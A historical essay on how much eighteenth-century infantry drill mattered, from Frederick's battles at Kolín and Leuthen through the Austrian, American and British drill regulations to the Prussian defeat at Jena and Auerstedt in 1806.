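Frederick tried to turn the Austrian right flank at Kolín in Bohemia on 18 June 1757, with about 34,000 men against 54,000. The Austrian commander, Leopold von Daun, held high ground from which he could watch the Prussians march, and he moved troops to meet them. The flank attack broke up into separate frontal assaults, and Frederick lost nearly 14,000 men.

By late November an Austrian army under Prince Charles of Lorraine, with Daun as second-in-command, had retaken much of Silesia. Frederick marched 274 kilometres in 12 days with part of his army and collected the survivors of a Prussian defeat at Breslau. He then had about 35,000 men against about 65,000 Austrians, who stood in a long line facing west, with the village of Leuthen at their centre.

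Frederick knew the ground from peacetime manoeuvres. He approached in four columns and sent cavalry and some infantry towards the northern end of the Austrian line. Charles took this for the main attack and moved his reserve north. The other columns turned south, hidden by a row of low hills and by fog. For a while Charles may have thought they were retreating.

The infantry marched south, keeping the distance between platoons exactly equal to a platoon's front. Once the heads of the columns had passed the southern end of the Austrian line, they turned towards it and continued until they were beyond it. The platoons then swung left on command, forming the Prussian army into a line of battle almost at right angles to the Austrian flank.

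Franz Leopold von Nádasdy, who commanded there, asked for help, but Charles still expected the attack in the north and ignored him. The first troops in the Prussians' path were Württembergers. They were Protestants, and the Austrian command had already doubted their willingness to fight Protestant Prussia. They fired steadily until the Prussians emerged from the smoke, then ran, which made the Bavarians behind them run too.

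Charles now ordered troops south, but his line had stretched to almost 10 kilometres. Even at a brisk 5 kilometres an hour, a battalion from the northern end needed two hours to reach the southern end. The Prussians reached Leuthen in 40 minutes. Austrian soldiers crowded in and around the village, 30 or more ranks deep, so most could not fire. The Prussians stormed the churchyard, and when Austrian cavalry tried to hit them from the side, Prussian cavalry attacked it from the front, flank and rear. Austria lost 22,000 men, more than half of them prisoners, and Prussia lost about 6,300.

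### What drill contributed to the victory

Drill best explains the minutes when the Prussian columns formed a line. The hills could hide the march but not the attack, so a ragged column would have had to close its gaps in view of the enemy. Nádasdy's men had time to turn their line and occupy a shallow ditch, but not to bring up a second army from the north. Cavalry drill also mattered, since Frederick's horsemen had learned to charge knee to knee at full gallop without losing formation.

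Fast loading is harder to credit with the result. Each infantryman had 60 rounds, and the leading troops had used them all by the time they overran the first Austrian line. At three shots a minute, 60 rounds last 20 minutes. Some participants thought the heavy guns on a hill west of the village had done more to win the battle than the infantry.

The two hours that Charles lost had other causes. Frederick knew the ground, so he could use the covered route, and his feint drew the Austrian reserve to the wrong end of the field. Charles also disregarded Nádasdy and had put doubtful troops on his weakest flank. The Austrians, too, had a common drill. Balisch's *Toward Centralization and Standardization in the Austrian Army of the Eighteenth Century* dates the first drill regulation for the whole Austrian infantry to 1749, eight years before the battle.

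Kolín is the most useful comparison with Leuthen, because Frederick had used the same drill and a similar plan there less than six months earlier, and lost. He was less heavily outnumbered at Kolín. The main difference was that Daun could see the march and responded to it. Two battles cannot settle the matter, but they suggest that drill let Frederick exploit an enemy's delay and could not cause the delay by itself. Later Prussian generals tended to remember the manoeuvre better than the conditions that had made it work.

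### An army of replacements

The war then tested whether the system could outlast the men who had learned it in peacetime. Losses as heavy as those at Kolín soon used up the long-serving soldiers. Regiments took shorter men, conscripts from occupied territory and prisoners of war, and the enemy held some of the cantons. Hohrath thinks that by 1759 at the latest the Prussian army bore little resemblance to the one that had marched out in 1756, and that its regiments had lost the regional unity that people thought made them strong.

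Yet Hohrath judges that the armies of the Seven Years' War were no less effective and flexible towards its end than at its beginning. This is some of the better evidence that standard movements can survive the replacement of the men who perform them. New men could learn the loading sequence and the step from the survivors, even if they had no neighbours from home in the ranks. But Prussia's enemies were losing their trained soldiers too, so an army could decline considerably and still match its opponents. Hohrath adds that historians have not yet studied in detail how the armies changed during the war.

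## How much of the drill survived in battle

Jakob Cogniazzo, a veteran of the Austrian army, wrote in 1779 that soldiers normally fired five rounds a minute on the drill square. In battle, weighed down by everything they carried, he thought it optimistic to expect one round a minute, or two at most. The historian Christopher Duffy puts the Prussian infantry at three rounds a minute in combat and thinks they could keep this up for long periods. Alexander Burns cites both estimates in his history blog, Kabinettskriege. As a share of Cogniazzo's five rounds, the rate of fire in battle was 60 per cent by Duffy's estimate and 20 to 40 per cent by Cogniazzo's.

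### Why the estimates differ

The two men were probably thinking of different armies. Cogniazzo knew the Austrians best, and the Prussians loaded faster. According to Burns, British troops fired two to three rounds a minute and the Russians perhaps one or two, because the Russians used buckshot, which took longer to load.

The length of the fight matters more. Burns estimates that a soldier with 60 rounds ran low after 30 to 45 minutes. That is 1.3 to 2 rounds a minute, close to Cogniazzo's figure, although Burns also accepts Duffy's. Military History Visualized's *Napoleonic Era Infantry Combat vs. Modern Combat*, which draws on the historian Brent Nosworthy, says men slowed down because the barrel was too hot to hold while loading after about 25 rounds, and that they had to stop after about eight minutes of continuous fire. Eight minutes at three rounds a minute is 24 rounds, so Duffy's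 figure may describe a burst of rapid fire, and Cogniazzo's the average over a whole fight, including pauses.

Ulrich Bräker, a Swiss whom recruiters had tricked into the Prussian army, fired in a burst at Lobositz in October 1756. In the passage that Weapons and Warfare quotes, he used up all his ammunition, and his musket grew so hot that he had to hold it by the strap. He doubted that he had hit anyone, and he deserted before the battle ended.

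Some of the slowness was also deliberate. A Prussian rule required half the platoons to stay loaded, which halved each man's rate of fire even when everyone followed the drill perfectly. A low rate of fire therefore does not prove that the drill had failed.

### How controlled fire broke down

Ernst von Barsewisch, a Prussian officer in the Seven Years' War, described a firefight that began as drilled. He ordered his platoon to make ready, present and fire, and the rest of the battalion followed. Then, he wrote, "we blasted away for a length of time". The enemy fired back vigorously, but the Prussians loaded faster. He doesn't say whether the platoons were still firing in turn, but his words suggest that they weren't.

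Platoon fire depended on spoken commands, which were very hard to hear with hundreds of muskets going off nearby. If an officer fell, his platoon had nobody to give those commands until someone else took over. Richard Kane, a British officer of the early eighteenth century, wanted the battalion commander to signal by drumbeat, so that six platoons scattered along the line would fire together. According to Weapons and Warfare, he objected to platoons firing one at a time at reviews. He evidently thought armies were rehearsing a display they should not repeat in war.

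Even when men could hear the orders, they soon fell out of time with one another. Military History Visualized quotes a General Mitchell, who described one man priming his musket while another levelled his, a third took rough aim and a fourth rammed down a cartridge. After a few shots, smoke hid the enemy. Some witnesses said they could not see even large bodies of troops more than 45 metres away. Officers then had little choice but to let each man fire when he was ready.

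The muskets added to the disorder. By one estimate, up to a fifth of shots misfired even in good conditions, and a flint wore out after 25 or 30 shots. A soldier who had to change his flint dropped out of the sequence while his neighbours carried on.

Soldiers also took shortcuts such as tap-loading, in which a man dropped the cartridge down the barrel and knocked the butt on the ground instead of using the ramrod. This saved time, but the shot lost much of its force and accuracy, according to Shooting UK's *The gun that defeated Napoleon*. Burns finds the practice among the Austrians at Mollwitz in 1741, the French at Lauffeld in 1747 and the British at Hubbardton in 1777. The British general Hawley complained in 1726 that German and Dutch infantry might learn to ram every cartridge in action, but his own men never would. Since tap-loading raised the rate of fire, an officer who counted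 only shots would have thought his men were improving.

The line seems to have held together better than the firing sequence. Officers and sergeants called file closers walked behind it. Querengässer (2025) writes in *The image of the common soldier in the 18th century* that their main work in battle was to fill the gaps left by casualties and keep the ranks straight. They could do this by pushing and pointing when nobody could hear an order.

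Soldiers also kept firing straight ahead. *How Far Is Musket-Shot* (Journal of the American Revolution, 2013) explains that eighteenth-century writers on fortification agreed slanting fire was ineffective, so they counted only on fire at right angles to a wall. The habit was regular enough for engineers to design around, whether or not drill had caused it.

### Canvas targets and real casualties

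Armies tested their muskets on large targets that represented a body of enemy troops. Military History Visualized reports a Prussian trial of 1810 in which soldiers fired at a target 90 metres long and 1.8 metres high. They hit it with 60 per cent of their shots at 70 metres, 40 per cent at 140 metres and 5 per cent at 210 metres. An all4shooters article cites higher figures from Scharnhorst's work on the effect of firearms, although the target was only 30 metres wide. On average, 69 per cent of 200 balls hit at about 75 metres and 48 per cent at about 150 metres.

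The two sets of figures are fairly close at short and medium range, but the 5 per cent at 210 metres looks wrong. Soldiers of the British East India Company practised at a target of the same height but only two feet (60 centimetres) wide, and hit it with 31 per cent of their shots at 73 metres and 8 per cent at 183 metres. Those figures come from David Harding's study of the company's weapons, as posted by a contributor to the forum The Napoleonic Wars. A target 150 times as wide should have been much easier to hit, even from 27 metres further back. Either the Prussian marksmen badly misjudged how far the ball would drop, or somebody miscopied the figure.

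Soldiers hit their targets far less often in battle than in trials. At Vitoria in 1813, the British fired about 800 rounds for every casualty they inflicted, a rate of 0.125 per cent. The hit rate in the Prussian trial at 140 metres was 40 per cent, about 320 times as high. The French military writer Guibert estimated one hit in 500 shots in battle, and the British historian Napier one in 300.

The trial and the battle differed in several other ways, so that ratio does not measure how much drill the men had forgotten. In battle, many balls that would have hit a canvas sheet passed between men or over their heads. Two balls that hit the same man counted as one casualty, though they would have counted as two hits on the canvas. *The Napoleonic Wars* adds that spent balls and grazes often did not count as wounds, and that some men spilled part of their powder to soften the recoil. Nobody shot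 back at the men in the trials, and smoke did not hide the canvas for long.

Burns thinks distance explains most of the low casualties. In Kabinettskriege's *How Close Ranged were Mid-Eighteenth-Century Firefights* (2018), he collects eyewitness estimates and concludes that infantry in the Seven Years' War usually fought at roughly 90 to 180 metres. At Leuthen, Barsewisch's officers ordered their men to fire at about 140 metres. At Vellinghausen in 1761, the lines were about 90 metres apart, and official reports imply that this was uncomfortably close. Burns acknowledges that these are guesses by frightened men, but they come from several armies and mostly agree.

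Officers often wanted their men to get closer before firing. At Germantown in 1777, the American soldier Joseph Plumb Martin had orders to hold his fire until he could see the buttons on the enemy's clothes, but the British fired first and the smoke hid their buttons. On the Plains of Abraham in 1759, the British did wait until the French were within about 40 metres, but Burns considers such cases rare. Peacetime exercises were misleading about firing distance too. The British general Cornwallis watched the Prussian review of 1785 and thought the troops came too close to their imaginary enemy before they fired.

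Distance cannot be the whole explanation, though. The French general Duhesme was surprised that his battalion hit only three or four men after firing for a long time at another battalion about 76 metres away. At that range, soldiers in the Prussian trials hit the target with well over half their shots.

A rough calculation shows how these causes multiply. Suppose that only a quarter of the shots at Vitoria came from within 140 metres and that the rest hit nobody. Suppose also that half the balls that would have struck a canvas sheet missed the men or hit somebody already wounded. The expected hit rate then falls from 40 per cent to 5, which is still 40 times the actual rate. Smoke, fear, bad loading and careless aim would have to explain that difference. Both assumptions are only illustrative, because nobody measured either share. Different guesses could make the part left for failed drill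 much larger or smaller.

### Mollwitz and Breslau

Most of the Prussian infantrymen at Mollwitz in 1741 had never been in a battle. They opened fire at 600 to 800 yards (roughly 550 to 730 metres), where they could hit almost nothing, which was a serious lapse by the standards of the drill book. But even after their cavalry and king had left the field, the battalions stayed in line, kept loading and advanced until the Austrians gave way.

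Mehring, a Marxist historian writing in 1910, gave the credit to the training under Frederick's father, whom he considered the real conqueror of Silesia. This view has some merit, since Frederick had reigned for less than a year. But the Prussians also had more men and more guns, and the Austrians had been tap-loading, which made their fire much less deadly. The Prussians may have won the firefight partly because the Austrians' drill broke down in a worse way than their own.

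The Prussian defeat at Breslau on 22 November 1757 shows that drill could not make up for being outnumbered three to one. Hawkins, in a popular account of the campaign, gives the Duke of Bevern 28,000 Prussians against some 84,000 Austrians. The Prussians held for several hours, but their line was too long for their numbers, and by two in the afternoon both ends had collapsed. They lost 6,350 men, or 23 per cent of their army, and killed or wounded 5,581 Austrians, or 7 per cent of the opposing force.

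Then the Austrians captured Bevern while he was reconnoitring, and his army marched away in disorder. The battalions at Breslau were well drilled but had nobody to tell them where to go, whereas the infantry at Mollwitz still had Schwerin to direct it after losing its king. The damage was not permanent, and survivors of Bevern's army stood in Frederick's line at Leuthen thirteen days after Breslau.

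### The soldier as automaton

The idea that drill turned soldiers into machines is almost as old as the Prussian system. *Discipline and Punish* (1975), by the French philosopher Michel Foucault, contains its best-known modern version. Foucault argued that by the late eighteenth century armies could make soldiers by correcting an untrained body posture by posture until it obeyed automatically. He drew on French ordinances that fixed the length and duration of each step, and linked Frederick II's love of drill to the period's fascination with mechanical figures.

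German historians have used similar images. Johannes Kunisch called the Prussian army a puppet-work. According to *Soldatische Subjektivität zwischen Kontrolle und Eigensinn*, linear tactics followed a machine model that excluded the soldier's own mind, so that a general could direct the army as a single body whatever his men's motives were. In the traditional account, fear held the army together, and officers kept men in tight lines partly to stop them from deserting. Its proponents' favourite evidence is Frederick's remark that a soldier should fear his officer more than the enemy.

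Querengässer argues that the remark applied only to the moment in battle when one man's flight could start a panic. Before the battle of Kesselsdorf in 1745, a Saxon cavalry colonel promised his men 12 ducats for every trophy they captured and ordered the officers behind them to run a sword through anyone who looked for a way to escape. In training, beatings were supposed to be rare. The Prussian regulation of 1750 kept recruits off guard duty for six weeks and told instructors to teach them kindly, without insults.

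Instructors did not always obey. Soldiers sang that their officers beat them like dogs. Querengässer warns that officers who wrote memoirs tended to describe themselves as kind and their colleagues as brutal. If the Russian officer Andrei Bolotov's memoir is accurate, his men enforced the drill on one another. He recalled that they agreed among themselves to give no lunch to anyone who had not first performed the musket drill without a mistake.

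Historians who have read soldiers' own writings generally reject the idea that soldiers fought like machines. Querengässer reports that Ilya Berkovich found incentives motivated most soldiers of the period more than threats did. Möbius, in *Ergebnisse der Magisterarbeit "Psychologische Aspekte friederizianischer Taktik im Siebenjährigen Krieg"*, accepts that the Prussian army was the most disciplined of its time but concludes that it could not function as a machine in combat. In their letters, the men judged their situation carefully, as professionals who wanted to survive. Religion comforted them, their regiment's reputation and the prospect of money encouraged them, and a brave and competent officer seems to have influenced them more than a violent one. Their feelings in battle ranged from terror to rage, which Möbius takes as evidence that beatings had not standardized their behaviour.

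Letters are an imperfect sample, because they come only from men who could write and whose families kept them. Groß, in a review of Möbius's *Mehr Angst vor dem Offizier als vor dem Feind* (2007), acknowledges that the writers were only part of the army, but says that their expectations did not differ much from other soldiers'. He is convinced by the argument against seeing soldiers as apathetic and coerced. Part of that argument is that battle required men to attack at a run in one action and stand still under cannon fire in another. Groß concludes that exact drill could at best provide a framework within which they reacted.

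Burns (2021), in *The Entire Army Says Hello*, used letters from archives in Britain, Germany and the Atlantic world to compare British and Prussian soldiers. Their service was broadly similar, so the Prussians were probably no more like automatons than the British. In *Infantry in Battle 1733–1783* (2024), he goes further, arguing that officers had to negotiate their authority. They earned credit with their men through inspiring acts, and religion and loyalty to the king helped sustain it. Burns writes in his introduction, quoted in Rocky Mountain Navy's *Book Shelf 26-06* (2026), that soldiers often ignored their officers' wishes about the range, intensity and duration of fire. They also took cover, ran when they were supposed to march, and avoided fighting hand to hand.

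In *Infantry in Battle 1733-1783*, Burns traces this behaviour to the soldiers' home villages, where people were used to arguing and going to court, according to Balkan_Dave's (2025) review. Balkan_Dave also points out that Russian serfs left few memoirs or letters, so the evidence is thinner for one of the largest armies in Europe.

This evidence does not fully refute Foucault, who was mainly describing what regulations were meant to do to the body. Soldiers did learn to load and march alike, but the letters show that their judgement did not become uniform and that they used it most under fire.

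### Friction or useful adaptation

Kunisch treated departures from the drill as the beginning of an army's collapse. Möbius replies that people at the time accepted them as a normal part of battle, and that linear tactics left room for flexible responses. Choosing between these views requires asking who benefited from each departure, because the soldier's interests sometimes differed from the army's.

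A platoon could fire more shots if its men fired at will. Suppose that 80 men in a platoon of 90 load and fire in 20 seconds and the other ten need 30. If the officer waits for everyone, the platoon fires twice a minute, or 180 shots. If each man fires when he is ready, it fires 260, which is 44 per cent more. But the officer has no loaded reserve, and he may not be able to make his men stop and move. Firing at will therefore suited a long exchange between two stationary lines much better than an advance or a fight in which cavalry might appear.

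Opening fire too early was more often friction. It kept the enemy at a distance, which a soldier might reasonably prefer, but it wasted ammunition and settled nothing. A reader of Burns's blog cites the historian Rory Muir on poor troops in the Napoleonic Wars who fired at extreme range to use up their cartridges and have an excuse to leave the line. Tap-loading was worse, because it saved each man a little effort but weakened the whole battalion's fire, and his officer could hardly see him doing it.

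Skirmishing began as a departure from drill and became an accepted practice. Kabinettskriege (2018) finds that some line regiments used their own skirmishers, often called flankers, before the French Revolution, though by no means everywhere. This contradicts what many people assume, that eighteenth-century commanders could not let ordinary infantry fight in loose order because the men would desert. According to Balkan_Dave, even the Prussians had a form of controlled skirmishing called *Heckenfeuer*, literally "hedge fire". In *The Realities of Infantry in Battle During the American Revolution*, Burns (2025) presents enlisted men as a source of tactical reform.

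The Prussian infantry's preference for shooting may be another example. In 1748 Frederick wanted his men to attack without firing, and promised them that the enemy would run from their bayonets and they would lose fewer men than in a long firefight. In the Seven Years' War they often stopped and fired anyway. By 1768 Frederick had changed his mind and wrote that superior fire decided battles, and that faster-loading infantry would beat slower-loading infantry except when attacking a defended position. His men had reached the same conclusion before he did, though his own defeats probably did more to persuade him than their disobedience.

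## One regulation for every regiment: Austria, America and Britain, 1749 to 1792

Two neighboring battalions could each keep to their drill under fire and still get in each other's way if they had learned different commands or marched at different speeds. This was a common problem in the eighteenth century because many armies left drill to their colonels. Austria in 1749, the United States in 1779 and Britain in 1792 each issued one drill for all their infantry. Prussia, whose army all three admired, had used a general regulation since 1702. The three reforms are the period's closest equivalent to a before-and-after test of uniformity between units, though all three armies changed more than their drill.

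### Austria: a regulation by committee

Maria Theresa, who inherited the Habsburg lands in 1740, later wrote that each of her regiments had manoeuvred in its own way and interpreted the same commands differently. Balisch's *The Emergence of the First General Drill Reglement in 1749* traces the confusion to manuals that colonels had written for their own regiments since the late seventeenth century. The manuals differed mainly in the speed of firing and in how a regiment changed formation. Many regiments were not well trained even in their own manual. General Regal, who wrote one of these manuals, complained that the army had as many different commands as generals. Yet he told his regiment that if a general contradicted his manual, they should obey that general only while he was in command.

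The colonels guarded this independence. In 1717 the Duke of Württemberg drafted a common regulation, and Prince Eugene of Savoy, the president of the war council, approved it. Field Marshal Guido von Starhemberg replied that he had written a manual for his regiment many years before and did not intend to change it. To keep the peace, Eugene dropped the plan. The council finally issued a regulation based on the draft in 1737, but it was largely not put into practice.

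Austria lost all four of its major battles against Prussia between 1741 and 1745, but in the same years it won most of its major encounters with the French, Bavarians and Spanish. An army with mixed drill could therefore still win battles. The Prussians also practised far more than the Austrians, so their advantage may have come as much from practice as from uniformity.

In 1748 Maria Theresa appointed a commission of generals under Prince Charles of Lorraine, and Leopold von Daun wrote the draft regulation. At one session a lieutenant and two sergeants demonstrated the drill of one Austrian regiment, the Prussian drill and Daun's. The generals also debated embroidery and drum rolls. They agreed that the officers' polearms were useless as weapons, but refused to replace them with muskets because they feared young officers would amuse themselves by firing during a battle.

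Daun's most useful change was to split the battalion into four divisions for manoeuvre instead of three. The battalion had four companies, so each captain could now command his own company in battle. The Prussian regulation of 1726 still divided five companies into four divisions.

Balisch shows that the commission worked from the Austrian manual of 1737 and, in discussing the drill, mentioned Prussia only in connection with the demonstration. The new regulation also kept the four-rank line, portable stakes against cavalry, and hand grenades, all of which the Prussians had given up. This is strong evidence that the Austrians did not simply copy the Prussian text, as earlier historians thought. But Prince Charles had proposed consulting the Prussian regulations, and Austrian generals attributed Prussia's victories partly to its general drill. The Austrians probably borrowed the idea of uniformity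 from Prussia and used their own material for the contents of the regulation.

The drill regulation went out to the infantry in June 1749. Its explanations were long and often confusing, but it had many engravings, which helped in an army whose soldiers spoke several languages. The commission also wanted permanent inspectors to keep the regiments' drill from diverging again. Maria Theresa refused, so Daun and other generals toured the regiments every year instead. In 1750 Daun, who had written the drill himself, reported that he was amazed by the regiments' progress.

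Annual camps, which also began in 1749, let regiments practise together. Cogniazzo, the Austrian veteran, described an early mock battle in which Hungarian soldiers fired their uniform buttons at the Austrians. The Austrians fired their ramrods back, and the exercise left several men dead and nearly a hundred wounded.

In the Seven Years' War the Austrians beat the Prussians in several major battles. Balisch gives much of the credit to the regulation and its strict enforcement, and found no further references in his sources to Austrian inferiority in drill or discipline. The absence of such references is better evidence for the regulation's effect than the victories are, because the Austrians greatly outnumbered the Prussians at Kolín and Breslau, and Frederick was also fighting other enemies.

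Even Balisch thinks the regulation would have meant little by itself. Maria Theresa also reformed the army's finances and recruiting, founded a military academy and raised the social standing of officers. But the infantry still had too many methods of firing, and it kept its fourth rank until after the Battle of Kolín in 1757. Balisch also thinks the generals were still no match for Frederick.

### America: Steuben's model company

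The Continental Army, which the American colonies raised in 1775 to fight Britain, inherited the British habit of leaving much to the colonel. Until 1778 it used the British manual of 1764, which the American Battlefield Trust's *The Manual Exercise, as Ordered by His Majesty in 1764* reproduces. The king's order fixed every motion of the musket, but for the movements of a whole regiment the text gives only the method that regiments "generally" practised. American colonels also used various militia treatises. Friedrich von Steuben, a former Prussian captain, complained that the regiments' marching step was "as varied as the color of our uniforms".

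The differences mattered most when regiments had to move together. Schellhammer (2013), in *The Impact of General von Steuben*, gives the example of a brigade of four regiments forming a line from a marching column. Each regiment has eight platoons, and each platoon must wheel twice in the right sequence, which makes 64 movements. At Germantown in October 1777, George Washington sent 11,000 men by night in four columns to converge on the British camp. Some units lost their way, and brigades collided in the fog and fired at one another. Uneven drill contributed to the defeat, but the fog would still have been a problem under a common drill.

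Steuben reached Washington's winter camp at Valley Forge, Pennsylvania, on 23 February 1778, with papers that falsely described him as a lieutenant general. According to *The Continental Army*, the US Army's official history (Wright 1983, chapter reproduced by History Carper), Steuben simplified the British musket drill and slowed it down so that men would perform it better. He also replaced the English marching pace of 60 two-foot steps a minute with the Prussian 75.

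Steuben also had the men march four abreast instead of in single file, which made the regiment more compact and let it form a line much faster. If each man takes up a metre of road, a regiment of 320 men in single file is 320 metres long. At 60 steps a minute, the last man arrives almost nine minutes after the first. With the men four abreast and marching at 75 steps a minute, the last man arrives less than two minutes after the leading rank.

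The new drill spread through the army as follows:

1. Washington formed a model company of men from every brigade, and Steuben began training it himself on 19 March.
2. Its members, with selected officers, spent six weeks teaching the other units at Valley Forge.
3. Four subinspectors, and a major in each brigade, supervised the instruction.
4. Washington banned all other drill until Steuben's had spread throughout the army.

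Steuben made concessions to his pupils. He explained the purpose of each exercise, and he told Benjamin Franklin that the Americans' attachment to British practice had forced him to accept many things against his principles. He required officers to drill their own men, which they had usually left to sergeants.

Congress approved the printed version, *Regulations for the Order and Discipline of the Troops of the United States*, on 29 March 1779. The first edition ran to three thousand copies, according to the American Revolution Institute. Steuben wanted to keep the text secret, but Washington overruled him because he hoped the militia would learn the same drill and send the army replacements who already knew it.

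The regulations also dealt with regiments of unequal size. A regiment drawn up in two ranks formed two battalions if it had more than 160 files. If it had fewer than 80, it joined another small regiment or stayed out of the line. A general could therefore expect most battalions to have between 80 and 160 files, however unevenly disease and desertion had reduced the regiments.

### What Monmouth shows

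The reformed army fought its first large battle near Monmouth Court House in New Jersey on 28 June 1778, when it attacked British troops marching from Philadelphia to New York. Colonel Joseph Cilley led a battalion of men from 18 other battalions who had never drilled together. The historians Mark Lender and Garry Stone told Mount Vernon that he took them through complicated manoeuvres, sometimes under fire, and forced the Royal Highlanders off the field. This is some of the most direct evidence from the period that a common drill could make soldiers from different units interchangeable.

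Cilley's men were not typical of the army, though. *The Monmouth Campaign by the Numbers* (Ecelbarger, 2025) shows that commanders had picked some of the best soldiers from sixteen brigades to form special battalions. Ecelbarger estimates that one in three of the men left in the main army had joined that year. Thousands of recruits had little or no training in the movements that kept a column compact, so columns grew longer on the march. By June, then, Steuben's drill had reached only part of the army.

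Learning the same movements also did not lead officers to make the same judgements. General Charles Lee led the advance force, made up of mixed commands under officers he didn't know. When the British counter-attacked, a sizeable part of his force retreated without his permission.

Some writers claim that Steuben transformed the army. The historian Larrie Ferreiro, in Smithsonian magazine's *The Prussian Nobleman Who Helped Save the American Revolution*, says Steuben's training enabled the Americans to stand "toe to toe" with the British. Schellhammer points to 20 May 1778, when Lafayette's 2,000 men escaped from about 10,000 British troops using manoeuvres he thinks they could not have managed before. The rest of the army turned out of its huts and formed a line in fifteen minutes, but without an earlier time for comparison, nobody can say how much quicker this was than the year before.

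Lender and Stone agree that the training helped but warn against exaggerating its effect. The core of the army had already fought well at Brandywine and Germantown, and the artillery, which Henry Knox had trained over the same winter, performed superbly at Monmouth. From 1777 many soldiers enlisted for three years or for the whole war instead of a single year, so more stayed long enough to learn from experience. Corral (2020) argues in *The Continental Army at Valley Forge, 1777 to 1778* that the army was transformed, but attributes this to changes in organization, equipment, leadership and policy as well as training.

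The battle was a tactical draw, and the British commander had orders to reach New York, not to hold New Jersey. Steuben probably made experienced soldiers much easier to combine, but the evidence doesn't suggest that he made an army out of an undisciplined crowd in three months.

Inspections may have been as valuable as the drill. Steuben inspected the main army regiment by regiment in the spring of 1779. According to Schellhammer, when the British advanced up the Hudson that May, Washington sent the Pennsylvania division first because it had recently passed inspection. A single standard let him compare units and know which were ready.

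### Britain: Dundas and the eighteen manoeuvres

The British took longer to agree on a common drill, although officers had complained about the lack of one for decades. Weapons and Warfare's *Frederick, Duke of York (1763-1827)* quotes James Wolfe, who fought at Dettingen in 1743 and afterwards criticized the infantry's "variety of steps" and disorderly lines. The field officer in charge of a regiment usually decided how to run it. Some regiments became models for others, while some suffered from neglect or their commanders' whims.

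Colonel David Dundas, who had fought in Germany in the Seven Years' War, complained that regiments with their own systems could not manoeuvre together. In 1788 he published *Principles of Military Movements*, illustrated with manoeuvres of the Prussian troops. The regulations of 1792 made eighteen of his manoeuvres compulsory for the infantry. According to Cambridge University Library's *The hollow square*, every infantry officer was supposed to receive a copy. Unofficial guides with diagrams had appeared by the end of the decade, which suggests that officers found the official text hard to learn from.

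The regulations gave regiments one step and one set of formation changes, so a general could put battalions from different garrisons into the same line. Not every officer welcomed them. Their effect in battle is hard to judge. Britain was at war with France within about a year, and many regiments had hardly had time to learn the new drill before the failed expedition to Flanders in 1793–94. Britain's later victories are no better as a test, because the Duke of York, who became commander-in-chief in 1795, also reformed the training and promotion of officers.

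The main criticism of Dundas was that he neglected light infantry. In the American war, the army had often fought in loose order against irregular troops. Dundas wanted to rid it of the habits it had formed there, because tactics that worked against irregulars might fail against European regulars. But some of those habits had made the infantry more adaptable. In Virginia in 1781, General William Phillips had ordered his men to practise forming two, three and four deep, and charging in each formation.

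A common drill could include light infantry. Steuben's system used skirmishers to cover a column from about a hundred yards away, and they withdrew through gaps once the column had formed its line. Britain issued separate regulations for riflemen and light infantry, but the compiler of a later manual, now at the National Library of Scotland, complained that they contained very little practical detail on extended order, in which soldiers spread out. Other approved books gave only general principles and left out the commands, so he compiled his own instructions, much as colonels had done before 1792.

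## The Prussian defeat of 1806 and Clausewitz's account of method

The Prussian army, whose drill Austria, America and Britain had all admired, collapsed in the autumn of 1806. Clausewitz served in the campaign. In *On War* he blamed Prince Louis Ferdinand at Saalfeld, and Tauentzien, Grawert and Rüchel at Jena, for attacking in Frederick's oblique order, which throws most of an army against one end of the enemy's line. In his view their way of fighting was out of date, and they showed "the most downright stupidity to which methodicism ever led". Methodicism was his word for acting by fixed methods. If he was right, uniformity helped to destroy the Prussian army.

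### Saalfeld, 10 October

Napoleon opened the campaign on 8 October, leading about 180,000 men north through the wooded hills of Thuringia. Napoleon & Empire's *Battle of Jena* puts the Prussians and their Saxon allies at about 130,000. They had formed three armies after what Blumberg describes as a month of bickering among the senior generals. The Duke of Brunswick, aged 71, led the largest. Prince Hohenlohe, aged 60, led the second, and General Rüchel shared command of the third.

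Hohenlohe's adjutant, Major von der Marwitz, later told a royal commission where his chief's troops had stood on 10 October. His report appears in *Das Preußische Offizierkorps und die Untersuchung der Kriegsereignisse* (1906), a collection by the German General Staff's historians. Marwitz counted 42,600 men in eight separate groups, and the forward posts alone stretched over some 45 kilometres. Prince Louis Ferdinand had 7,300 of them at Saalfeld. Marwitz estimated that 40,000 French soldiers, in two corps, were there or on their way.

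Marshal Jean Lannes's corps attacked first, beat the Prussians and killed the prince. The prince had no support close behind him because headquarters had ordered Hohenlohe to pull his main body back to the river Saale.

### Jena, 14 October

On 13 October the Prussian command decided to retreat north. Brunswick took the main army, and Hohenlohe stayed near Jena with about 38,000 men to cover him. Another 15,000 under Rüchel were near Weimar, to the west. That day Lannes's troops began to climb the Landgrafenberg, a steep hill above Jena. According to Napoleon & Empire, the Prussians had left it unguarded because they thought nobody could get an army up it. Hohenlohe-Schillingsfürst writes in *Jena und Prenzlau* that Hohenlohe was already marching to clear the hill when headquarters forbade him to fight that day. During the night the French hauled their guns to the top.

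Tauentzien met the first attack in thick fog soon after six in the morning. He had 6,000 to 8,000 men against Lannes's 20,000 and lost the villages he held. According to History of War's *Battle of Jena, 14 October 1806*, he counter-attacked at about half past nine, cut Lannes's force in two and retook the villages. He then withdrew because more French troops were coming round both his flanks.

Late in the morning, Grawert led most of the available infantry towards the village of Vierzehnheiligen. His battalions advanced as steadily as Frederick's had. Then they halted within musket range and fired platoon volleys at French skirmishers, who hid behind hedges and fences and suffered little. The Prussians stood in the open for almost two hours. One regiment left its place, and its officers had to force it back. The command considered a bayonet charge, but Grawert thought the men were by then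 too shaken, so Hohenlohe waited for Rüchel.

While he waited, the French army on the field grew from about 46,000 men at the start of the battle to 96,000 by half past twelve. It attacked along the whole front at about one o'clock, and by half past two Hohenlohe's troops were fleeing.

Rüchel had received the call for help at nine. Hohenlohe-Schillingsfürst calls Rüchel's slowness an unsolved riddle, but History of War gives a timetable that explains much of it. Rüchel marched for an hour and then spent another changing from marching to fighting formation. Meanwhile a message arrived that all was going well at Jena. He reached Kapellendorf, just behind the battlefield, at one o'clock. His infantry attacked in perfect order, drove back the French skirmishers and took some guns, but broke about half an hour later.

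The Prussians and Saxons lost 11,000 to 12,000 dead and wounded at Jena, and 15,000 prisoners. The French lost about 5,000 men.

### Auerstedt and the collapse

Marshal Davout met the main Prussian army the same day near Auerstedt, to the north, with a single corps. Napoleon believed he had beaten that army himself. Napoleon & Empire puts Davout's force at 20,000 to 26,000 men against 60,500. Brunswick was mortally wounded, and the king appointed nobody to replace him. The Prussians lost 10,000 dead and wounded, 3,000 prisoners and 115 guns, and Davout lost about 4,500 men.

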